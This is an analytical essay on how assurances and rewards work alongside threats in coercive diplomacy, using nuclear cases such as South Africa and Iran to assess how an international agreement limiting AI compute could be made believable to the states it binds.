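# Assurances and rewards for compliance in international AI agreements

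## Why a threat needs a promise attached

Coercion in international politics means using threats to change what another state does. The coercer is the state or coalition that makes the threat, and the target is the state it threatens. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that any such threat has two halves. "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it also means "And if you stop I won't." Otherwise, the listener gains nothing by stopping. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, gives the extreme case, in which the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but leaves them no choice.

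An assurance is a promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. Proposals for international agreements to limit AI development rely on threats, such as cutting off a state's supply of chips or sabotaging its data centres. They describe in some detail how to catch a violator, but contain much less about what a state that complies can count on. Most of the evidence about assurances comes from nuclear and sanctions diplomacy, where governments have been making and breaking them for decades.

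Threats have a poor record. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the political scientist Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), gives success rates for US threats of 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. These figures do not prove that threats fail for lack of assurances. Coercers may issue threats mainly in hard cases, since a target inclined to give way might do so before anyone threatens it. But the United States does neglect assurances. In its National Security Strategy documents since 1987, threats outnumber assurances by thirteen to one on average.

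### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening consequences for it. The coercer announces the consequence, or arranges for it to follow automatically, and then waits. Compellence, Schelling's term, means forcing an act, such as withdrawing, dismantling something or handing something over. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, distinguishes the two by outcome, with deterrence preserving the status quo and compellence changing it.

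The promise is much easier to believe in deterrence, where the target only has to stay where it is. Every day that the target stays back and nobody shoots, the coercer visibly keeps its word. A compellent demand offers no such record. In Schelling's example, the coercer orders the target to move back a mile and promises not to shoot and not to come back later for a second mile. The target has to move before it can learn whether either promise was good. Compellence also raises questions that "stay where you are" does not, such as how far to move and by when. Where compliance takes months or years, the coercer also needs a way to hold the target to it after the pressure has stopped, either by taking a pledge or hostage or by keeping the ability to resume the pressure.

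An AI agreement would involve both deterrence and compellence. A ban on training runs that no one has begun is deterrence. An order to halt a project already under way is closer to compellence, as Schelling noted of any demand that an opponent stop what it is already doing. So is an order to move existing chips into buildings that foreign inspectors can enter. Since American and Chinese companies are already training advanced systems, enforcement would probably start with compellence and shift to deterrence later. If so, the target must rely on the least believable promises first, before the coercer has had a chance to build a record of keeping its promises.

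### Four promises that are easy to confuse

*Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly 2025) distinguishes several kinds of promise that diplomats and scholars often conflate. Suppose a coercer demands that a target shut down a large AI training run and threatens to cut off the target's chip supply if it refuses.

"Shut it down and the chips keep coming" is a narrow, conditional assurance that a coercer can give while remaining openly hostile in every other respect.

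A general reassurance of peaceful intent is unconditional. Pauly words it as "I mean you no harm." States use it to calm rivals who might mistake defensive arming for preparation to attack. It is hard to combine with a threat, because a coercer does mean harm if the target refuses, and needs the target to believe that.

A reward, which Pauly calls an inducement, is a benefit on top of escaping the harm, such as money, trade or access to technology. A security guarantee is a commitment to defend another state from attack. It goes well beyond a promise not to attack, since honouring it may mean fighting a war.

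The distinctions matter because one kind of promise can rarely substitute for another. An offer of investment will do little to reassure a target that expects the cut-off to come whatever it does. If the target mainly fears a third country, the coercer's own assurance does not address that fear.

The line between an assurance and a reward blurs once the harm has started. In 2019 the Trump administration offered North Korea relief from some sanctions, plus aid and investment, in return for giving up its nuclear weapons. Lifting a penalty that exists to force compliance fulfils an assurance, while the aid and investment are rewards. But a target that has come to regard the penalty as permanent may see its removal as a reward too. US limits on chip sales to China already have this ambiguity. They predate any agreement, and Washington tightened them again in November 2026, according to BigGo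 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments might well disagree about whether lifting them would fulfil an assurance or grant a reward.

### The compliance condition

The formula below shows how the two halves of a threat combine. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and does not come from the coercion literature.

Let P be the harm the punishment would do to the target, and k what the target would lose by complying. Let r be the chance of punishment if the target defies the demand, and q the chance if it complies. If the coercer also offers a reward, let W be its value and s the chance that the target receives it. These are all the target's own estimates, which the coercer may misjudge.

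A target that defies expects to lose rP. A target that complies pays k for certain, still expects to lose qP, and expects to gain sW. Compliance is the better choice when its total cost is lower:

k + qP − sW < rP

Moving the terms around gives the compliance condition:

(r − q)P + sW > k

The size of the punishment, P, multiplies the gap between r and q, not r alone. A coercer who thinks only about credibility (r) and severity (P) can overlook q.

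Take P = 100, k = 30 and no reward. At first the target puts the chance of punishment at r = 0.8 if it defies and q = 0.1 if it complies. Complying reduces the expected punishment by 70, which is more than the 30 the target loses by complying, so it complies. Suppose the coercer then moves forces closer and its politicians talk of ending the target's programme for good. The target becomes surer that defiance will bring punishment, and r rises to 0.9. But it also starts to suspect that the attack will come even if it complies, and q rises to 0.65. Complying now reduces the expected punishment by only 25, so the target defies. The harsher posture made the threat more believable but weakened the assurance that compliance would prevent punishment, a trade-off scholars call the assurance dilemma.

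| Posture | r | q | P | (r − q)P | Target's choice when k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 | Complies |
| Harsher | 0.9 | 0.65 | 100 | 25 | Defies |
| Harsher, with double the punishment | 0.9 | 0.65 | 200 | 50 | Complies |
| Punishment equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | any | 0 | Defies |

The third row shows that a severe enough punishment can make up for a weak promise, provided some gap remains. *When Do Threats Work?* makes the same point. Targets are never completely certain, and they accept a larger risk of being punished after complying when the punishment for defiance is worse. Iran partially scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under severe military threat, even though no one tried to assure it. Relying on severity is still risky, because the steps that raise P often raise q too. Once the gap closes, as in the last row, no amount of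 punishment helps. Pauly gives the example of the fool in *King Lear*, who faces a whipping whether he tells the truth, lies or keeps quiet, and so says whatever he likes.

The formula assumes that punishment would hurt a state equally before and after it complies, but a state that has already given up its chips or weapons may be far more vulnerable. It also treats a government as a single actor that weighs average outcomes, and few governments decide that way. It still helps identify which of the six quantities a given clause in an agreement is supposed to change.

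### What an AI agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), is one of the most detailed draft agreements. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, mainly by controlling compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The draft measures a training run, the process that produces a model, by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP). It bans runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it.

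Other drafts are more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found four that set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A target's cost of complying, k, would differ greatly between the two ends of that thousandfold range.

A ceiling on compute weakens over time because better methods get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, three years after signing, a training run just under the ceiling would achieve what had taken 27 times as much compute at signing. They would therefore also restrict some AI research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify such restrictions. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors,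 is especially worrying because it could speed up these improvements in methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training.

None of this can rely on trust. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Satellites can help find the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a powerful Nvidia AI chip), drawing about 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable if no one tries to conceal it. Smaller sites are much harder to find. If a state is actively hiding its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

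The usual case for verification is that it catches cheats, which raises r in the compliance condition. It also lowers q, which matters just as much. A state that has hidden nothing may be unable to prove it, and a coercer that punishes on suspicion will sometimes punish the innocent. Suppose the coercer punishes if and only if its inspectors report a violation. Then r is the chance that they catch a real violation, and q is the chance of a false alarm. With false alarms at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, a fall in detection from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the value of the gap from 70 to 30, which no longer exceeds k. A rise in false alarms from 0.1 to 0.5, with detection still at 0.8, has the same effect.

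### The threats on offer

The mildest proposed penalty is to cut off the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. This is feasible because so few firms make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for advanced chips, and that TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues would aim export controls mainly at states outside the agreement. They would respond to a state or group found to be working towards superintelligence with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions first, and then, if those failed, with other ways of disrupting the work.

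*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a concept centred on sabotage. It assumes that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable military advantage. Each would threaten to disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, and fear of losing those projects would hold both back. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation, so a state would act when it saw a rival's project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. It could use espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, and at the extreme the conflict could widen into broader hostilities.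 One suggested red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, and the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

Like any other threat, MAIM needs a promise attached. A state that stays behind the red line has to believe that its data centres will survive, and that depends on how a nervous rival interprets what it observes from a distance. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks to clarify the red lines, although they also regard some ambiguity as an asset. Ambiguity may help with r, since a cautious state will keep well back from a line it cannot locate. But it is also likely to raise q, because such a state can never be sure that it has kept back far enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which criticises the scheme on several other grounds, ends by calling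 for research on combining threats with inducements and credible assurances.

As of December 2026, no binding US–China limit on AI development exists. The two presidents' September summit ended without one (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

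## Working out why the target doubts it will be spared

A coercer that punishes a state loses money, trade or soldiers' lives. Once the target has complied, the coercer appears to have no reason to accept these losses, so theorists of coercion long assumed that targets would believe the promise to spare them. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that targets often have good reason to doubt it. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the article that introduced the theory, used the Iranian nuclear negotiations as its example. In the compliance condition, q is the chance of punishment after compliance. The theory explains why a target may think q is so high, and why q tends to rise when a coercer tries to raise r.

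### Why a coercer might punish a state that has complied

Some coercers never intend to spare the target. A government that has already chosen war may keep talking because diplomacy hides its preparations and helps it blame the other side afterwards. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding to fight. A coercer may also find the punishment itself useful. During the 1975 crisis over the *Mayaguez*, an American ship whose crew Cambodia had taken hostage, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes as a lesson to others, even after securing the crew's release.

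If a coercer openly demands the removal of the target's government, no assurance will help, because complying is as bad for that government's leaders as the punishment. If it wants the government gone but demands only disarmament, the leaders have to consider that disarming may make their overthrow easier. When asked what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a senior Bush administration official answered "Take a number," which contained no demand that Iran could comply with.

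Other coercers intend to keep their promises but cannot. If a coercer imposes one set of sanctions over both a weapons programme and human rights abuses, a target willing to give up only the weapons gets no relief. For that target q is as high as r, so it may as well keep the weapons. Pauly calls such demands entangled. Events can also entangle issues that negotiators had kept separate. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five detainees. Iran released them, and the money went to Qatar, where its spending was to be supervised. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

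Allies and legislators can also make the target doubt it will be spared. A coercer recruits them to strengthen its threat, but some may want more from the target than the coercer does and may be able to punish it on their own. Pauly calls these members spoilers. At Fort William Henry in 1757, a French general agreed terms with a defeated British garrison, but France's Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the British as they left. The danger grows with the number of spoilers. If each of three members in a hypothetical coalition has an independent 20 percent chance of punishing a compliant target, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

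A coercer may also change its mind because of what it learns. A state that opens a secret facility to inspectors proves that it had been lying, which may anger the coercer or persuade the coercer that it had asked for too little. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this the cheater's dilemma, in which a state that admits to cheating looks more likely to be hiding something else. Its safest course is to admit only what the coercer already knows.

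These dangers account for much of the assurance dilemma. A larger coalition can do more harm but contains more potential spoilers. A law that obliges a president to impose sanctions makes them more certain but harder to lift. Occasionally a coercer loses control all at once. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, gives the example of a German commander who readied a bombing raid in 1940 to back up his demand that Rotterdam surrender. The city surrendered, but his order to hold the raid reached the air base too late, and the planes dropped sixty tons of bombs.

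Pauly suggests three remedies. The coercer can tie each demand to its own penalty, show that it has its spoilers under control, and tell the target what the coercer already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. None of these guarantees that the coercer will keep its promise, but Pauly thinks targets care most about whether it will punish them straight away. They may still make a deal if they fear only that the coercer will break its word some years later.

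### South Africa and the price of two demands

Pauly tests the theory on four governments that the United States pressed to give up nuclear weapons programmes. For each, Pauly finds the moments when leaders debated whether to comply, and works out how far they believed the threat and the promise. If they gave in to the threat alone, assurance was unnecessary. If they refused because they thought the United States was bluffing or that they could bear the punishment, weak threats better explain the refusal.

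From 1975 the United States and others pressed South Africa to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors and to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador threatened serious consequences, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance offered to show photographs of the site. South Africa called off a planned test but later built six bombs.

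South Africa's leaders had taken the threat seriously. That August their embassy in Washington reported that mandatory UN sanctions had come closer. But it also judged that the Carter administration could hardly stop the momentum of American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa, even if it wanted to. The governments demanding that South Africa sign the treaty also wanted an end to apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. South African officials expected the sanctions to last as long as apartheid did. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

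Sanctions were doing real damage by September 1985, when a South African cabinet committee met to decide how to respond and kept to the existing plan for seven bombs. The next year the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which combined the nuclear and apartheid demands in one law. When the foreign minister, Pik Botha, hinted that South Africa might join the treaty with reservations, an American envoy refused any conditions and warned that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

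This is good evidence of what South African officials believed, but weaker evidence of what they would have done if the demands had been separate. Dropping the apartheid demand while keeping up the nuclear one would have tested that. In 1981 Reagan let Botha know that he was not pressing for majority rule, but at the same meeting he eased the nuclear pressure as well. Botha still would not sign, on the grounds that uncertainty about whether South Africa had the bomb was a useful deterrent. That suggests a high cost of complying, k, which separating the demands would not have reduced.

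South Africa's eventual disarmament does not settle the matter. The country dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, when it was also ending apartheid, and President Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions on the day its signature took effect. Pauly attributes the decision mainly to domestic politics, above all the white government's refusal to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor. The way South Africa disarmed fits the theory better. Its officials had watched the confrontation between inspectors and Iraq and feared similar treatment, so they destroyed evidence and kept the former arsenal secret until March 1993. Pauly's argument would be weaker if South Africa had signed the treaty while expecting the apartheid sanctions to continue, or if records showed that ministers thought the sanctions harmless.

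### Iran, where the theory fails once

Pauly accepts that the theory cannot explain Iran's retreat in 2003, which came without any assurance. With American troops in neighbouring Iraq and Afghanistan, Iran suspended uranium enrichment, the process that produces fuel for reactors or, taken further, material for bombs. It also broke up an organised effort to build five warheads, but continued some of the research in secret or under civilian cover. Iran reportedly sent Washington a letter offering wider talks, which first asked the United States to stop trying to change Iran's political system. Washington did not respond.

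Iran is the most informative of the four cases because the threat and the promise varied separately over the following years. From 2003 to 2005 Iran negotiated with France, Germany and Britain, while the United States stayed out and remained free to punish Iran whatever the others agreed. The talks failed. In 2006 the United States joined an offer that left room for some Iranian enrichment, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ruled out security assurances, and Iran refused. President Obama began in 2009 with friendly messages and held off on further sanctions. Iran rebuffed him too, which Pauly attributes partly to the sanctions not yet hurting enough.

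The breakthrough came when Iran faced severe pressure and had some reason to think that complying would relieve it. Its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and American forces prepared visibly for air strikes. The Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights. It negotiated a law under which, in practice, Congress could block a deal only with two-thirds majorities in both houses. It also worked to dissuade Israel from attacking Iran on its own, and secret talks between Washington and Tehran began in mid-2012, as the danger of an Israeli strike was fading. The negotiators did not insist that Iran confess to past weapons work that American intelligence already knew about. Under the resulting Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium,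 and to accept intrusive inspections.

The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Before the agreement, Iranian oil exports had bottomed out at just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 they had fallen below half a million. Despite this greater economic pain, Iran did not concede again. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit, which suggests that economic pain alone was not enough. Pauly calls this a natural quasi-experiment. The comparison is striking, but the demands had changed as well as the assurance. The Trump administration now made twelve demands that went well beyond the nuclear programme, so complying would have required more of Iran.

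Much of the account of 2015 comes from American officials, who had reason to defend their record. Much of the evidence about Iranian fears comes from public speeches, and a government that refuses to comply has a reason to claim that complying would be useless. Private Iranian records would be better evidence. If they showed that the leaders signed to relieve the economic pain or to gain the right to enrich uranium, and gave no thought to Congress or Israel, the 2015 case would count against the theory, as the 2003 case does.

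Captured recordings of private discussions show that Saddam Hussein and his advisers came to believe during the 1990s that no amount of cooperation would end sanctions. They saw their choice as one between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. If they had dismissed the threats as a bluff or the sanctions as bearable, Pauly's explanation would fail.

The invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein led Libya's Muammar Qaddafi to ask for assurances before giving up his weapons programmes in 2003. If he had given them up promptly without assurances, that would have counted against the theory. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple him.

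### Strong coercers and the next demand

A target may also resist because it expects the coercer to make further demands. The political scientist Todd Sechser calls the result Goliath's curse. A strong state can win a war with smaller losses, so it has less reason to stop at one demand. A weak state that gives in easily encourages more demands, so it may fight even when it expects to lose, to gain a reputation for toughness. Sechser later found, across many countries, that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has a history of aggression towards them, or can project its power over long distances. Those patterns fit a fear of further demands, but Sechser acknowledges that they cannot prove this fear is the cause.

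A coercer can make its target doubt that it will be spared by adding demands after the target offers concessions. When Japan offered concessions in 1941 to end the American oil embargo, President Roosevelt added two conditions in September and ten more demands in November. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* argues that Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, and chose war.

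Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think Sechser's explanation is more complicated than necessary. A target that expects intolerable demands whatever it does gains nothing by conceding, even if it doesn't care about a reputation for toughness. Their own theory is that power makes a coercer's threats more believable and its assurances less so. A strong coercer can compensate with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not asking compliant states for more.

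They tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China demands recognition of its sovereignty over the Diaoyu (or Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces in the region. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The table gives the average change in respondents' answers, before adjusting for personal characteristics.

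| Fact about China | Belief in its threat (five-point scale) | Belief in its assurance (five-point scale) | Resolve to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The results supported both parts of the theory. Power strengthened the threat but weakened the assurance, while a record of restraint strengthened the assurance without detectably weakening the threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

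But power still helped China overall, because it added more to the threat than it took from the assurance. The researchers also found no interaction between China's power and its record with Vietnam, so the survey doesn't support their suggestion that strong states need a reputation for restraint more than weak ones do. The effects were also modest. On its own, the record with Vietnam explained about 2 percent of the variation in how far people believed China's assurance. The researchers asked whether China would still contest the American military presence "at a later date", which measures fear of future pressure better than fear of immediate punishment. Government officials in a real crisis might also reason differently from members of the public imagining one.

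### How often coercion works

Published success rates for coercion range from 18 to 71 percent, mainly because researchers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| US threats, in three separate counts | 18, 29 and 31 percent succeeded |
| Attempts by stronger states to compel weaker ones | 36 percent succeeded |
| Fifteen prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy | No complete success, and more failures than partial successes |
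| Attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by economic or military threats | 71 percent succeeded (15 of 21) |

The third row comes from a 2003 study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, which Cebul and colleagues cite. The last is Pauly's own count, which uses a generous definition of success that includes any nuclear concession, even a temporary one. South Africa appears twice, for the test it cancelled in 1977 before building its bombs and for the disarmament that Pauly attributes mainly to domestic politics. Reclassifying both as failures lowers the success rate to 62 percent. Another four successes involve West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan (twice), which depended on American protection and so had unusually strong reasons to comply.

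The rate also depends on which cases are counted. Pauly notes that the nuclear rate would fall, though it would stay above 50 percent, if it included programmes that coercers considered confronting but left alone, and one that they attacked without trying coercion. The record also contains few broken promises, perhaps because a coercer that nobody believes does not reach a deal. For these reasons, Pauly does not treat the 71 percent figure as evidence for or against the theory.

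### Weak threats and excessive demands

The main rival explanations for why coercion fails don't involve assurance. One is that the threats are too weak. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, for instance, argues that the United States is so powerful that it can carry out its threats with little sacrifice, so targets learn little about its resolve from them. On this view, coercers should threaten more convincingly. Another is that coercers ask for too much, in which case they should ask for less.

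Weak threats do not explain well why South Africa resisted pressure in 1977 and 1985, or why Iraq did in the 1990s, since leaders in both countries believed the threats and wanted relief from the sanctions. Weak threats better explain Iran's indifference to Obama's early approaches. Iran's retreat in 2003 shows that a frightening enough threat can by itself make a target back down.

Excessive demands are harder to rule out. Pauly accepts that they help to explain Iraq's defiance after 1998, when the United States had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. They could also explain much of South Africa's defiance, because a government built on white rule could hardly abolish apartheid and survive. Several demands that share one penalty are hard to distinguish from a single very large demand, but a coercer can test which problem it faces by attaching a separate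 penalty to each demand. If the target then concedes on one issue, the shared penalty was the obstacle. If it still refuses, the demand itself was probably excessive. The 2015 agreement with Iran is the best example of a coercer separating its demands and getting a concession, though it changed several other things at the same time.

The evidence suggests that assurance helps only if the target already fears the punishment. Severe threats can win partial concessions without assurance, as they did from Iran in 2003, but Iran accepted its most extensive and verifiable limits only when it faced severe threats and also had assurance. The trade-off between threat and assurance is less rigid than the word "dilemma" suggests. Pauly rates the threat to Iran between 2012 and 2015 as highly severe and credible, and the assurance as highly credible too. A coercer can therefore achieve all three, but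 it has to work at the assurance separately.

### Five fears about an AI agreement

Nearly all this evidence concerns a strong coercer and a much weaker target. The United States and China are closer to equals, and Pauly expects promises between equals to be easier to believe, because each side can punish the other for breaking its word. But the United States would have to act to lift its existing limits on chip sales, and *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* suggests that a promise to do this is harder to make believable than a promise not to launch an attack.

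A state that refuses to limit its AI development may have any of at least five fears, and a remedy for one may do nothing to ease another. Records of its private deliberations would be the best evidence of which fear matters, but negotiators will rarely have them. The state's demands and the steps it takes to protect itself will usually be better evidence than its speeches.

1. It will be punished anyway. The state halts a training run, and the coercer cuts off its chips or sabotages its data centres regardless. A state with this fear will ask which penalties end after which steps, who has the power to lift them, and whether legislators or allies could impose new ones. In 2021 Iran asked for a commitment that no future American government would abandon a revived nuclear deal, which a US official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." If officials privately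 expect chip controls to continue because of trade or Taiwan, the coercer has entangled its demands.

2. New demands will follow. In an AI agreement this fear is partly justified from the start, because a fixed ceiling on compute weakens over time, which gives the other side a reason to ask for a lower one. The state will press for fixed numbers, an expiry date and a veto over amendments. If it accepts a strict limit today but rejects a vague power to revise the limit later, it is probably more worried about the next demand than about this one.

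3. Inspectors will collect targets or secrets. Iraq had reason to fear that a list of its former weapons sites could guide air strikes, and South Africa expected inspectors at one enrichment plant to discover its foreign suppliers. Visitors to a data centre might learn where its power comes from, how its operators guard it, or how its developers train their models. A state with this fear may agree to the limit itself but argue over who the inspectors are, what equipment they bring and where their data goes. Since a cheat would raise the same objections, negotiators could offer a method that confirms compliance and reveals little else. An honest state has good reason to accept it, while a cheat will probably find something new to object to.

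4. A secret programme will overtake it. Here the danger comes from a rival that signs the agreement and carries on in hiding, so a perfect promise not to punish would make no difference. The state will care most about inspecting the other side. It may also spend heavily on watching foreign data centres and keep chips and staff ready to resume work quickly. If better access to the rival's sites makes it willing to accept stricter limits on its own, this was probably the fear holding it back.

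5. The agreement will fix it in second place. Even if everyone complies, a freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it begins. A state with this fear will bargain over the starting date, over how many chips each side may keep, and over what happens to models that already exist. It may become more willing to sign as it catches up. If it still objects after negotiators have offered full inspection of the other side and a believable promise not to punish, they need to look at k, the cost of complying, and change the terms of the limit itself.

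## Choosing a device that makes the promise costly to break

A target that expects punishment or further demands even after it complies doubts that the coercer will still want to keep its promise. The coercer can respond by arranging to lose something if it breaks its word. Most of the theory on how to do this comes from research on threats, and some of it must be adapted to apply to promises.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back their words with costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will suffer later only if they fail to do as they said. They sink costs when they spend something at the outset that they cannot get back whatever happens next, such as the money to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

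A coercer whose promise binds it never to punish cannot respond when the target cheats, so r (the chance of punishment after defiance) falls along with q (the chance after compliance). The device should therefore penalise the coercer only for punishing a target that has complied, and someone has to judge whether the target has done so.

### What each kind of cost changes

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's pair of mechanisms is incomplete. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on the sender's conduct, which makes four combinations. Quek adds installment costs, which are fixed and come due later, such as the expense of running a foreign base after building it. Quek also adds reducible costs, which the sender pays now and can recover by keeping its word.

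An example with made-up numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the target has shut down its training run, but the coercer would gain 20 by sabotaging its data centres anyway. Each device below involves a loss of 30.

| Device | Coercer's result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise | What it then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | Breaking it |
| Sunk cost | −30 | −10 | Breaking it |
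| Installment cost | −30 | −10 | Breaking it |
| Reducible cost, fully recoverable | 0 | −10 | Keeping it |
| Tied hands | 0 | −10 | Keeping it |

A cost the coercer bears whether or not it keeps its promise lowers both results equally, so the coercer still gains 20 by breaking it. A cost that depends on betrayal lowers only the result of breaking the promise. The last two rows give identical results, but with a reducible cost the coercer has already handed over the 30, while with tied hands someone has to make it pay afterwards.

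Quek tested all four kinds of cost in a survey of 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each respondent also read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
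|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only the reducible cost made the threat more believable at both levels. A small cost of any other kind did no better than no cost, and even a large installment cost did not clearly do better. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. A cost of zero ought to mean the same in every experiment, but the zero-cost scores differ by more than a point, so the wording probably affected the answers. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. Quek tested only threats, and people may judge a promise to hold back differently.

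CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four types to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs) and continuing verification and chip accounting in data centres (installment costs). By the arithmetic above, the expense of chip accounting would not stop a coercer from breaking a promise. Chip accounting is useful because what inspectors learn from it can lower the rate of false alarms.

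### Why an insincere state may pay too

Sunk costs could still help if only a sincere state were willing to pay them. That is plausible for threats, since a state unwilling to fight gains less from spending heavily on a bluff, but it is often untrue for assurances. Suppose the target's compliance is worth 40 to the coercer. A sincere coercer would spend up to 40 to be believed. One that plans to take the compliance and then gain another 20 through sabotage would spend up to 60, so it would pay any sum that the sincere coercer would.

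Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal works if a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, even if an honest one loses nothing. Giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack comes close to meeting this test, because an aggressor loses more by it than a state with no plans to attack. But it can also leave the honest state more exposed. Yoder thinks this is one reason why showing good intentions is harder than showing resolve, and that shifting power is another. A state that is growing stronger, such as one that expects its lead in AI to widen, has every reason to cooperate while others can still constrain it, so its good behaviour now reveals little about how it will behave later.

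The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed building trust in steps. In his model, two states deal with each other twice, with more at stake the second time. Neither knows whether the other is benign, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. The first-round stakes must be high enough to tempt a hostile state into cheating at once, but low enough that a benign state will take the risk. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out payoffs for this game. With those payoffs, if each side sees a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the first-round stakes must be between 40 and 67 percent of the second-round stakes. If each sees only a 10 percent chance, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of the game, intermediate stakes did work best. But players cooperated much less than the model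 predicts, particularly when trust started low, as it would in an AI agreement between rivals.

### Public pledges

The easiest way for leaders to tie their own hands is to promise in public, as President Kennedy did in 1962 when he pledged not to invade Cuba. A leader who breaks a public promise risks political damage, known as audience costs.

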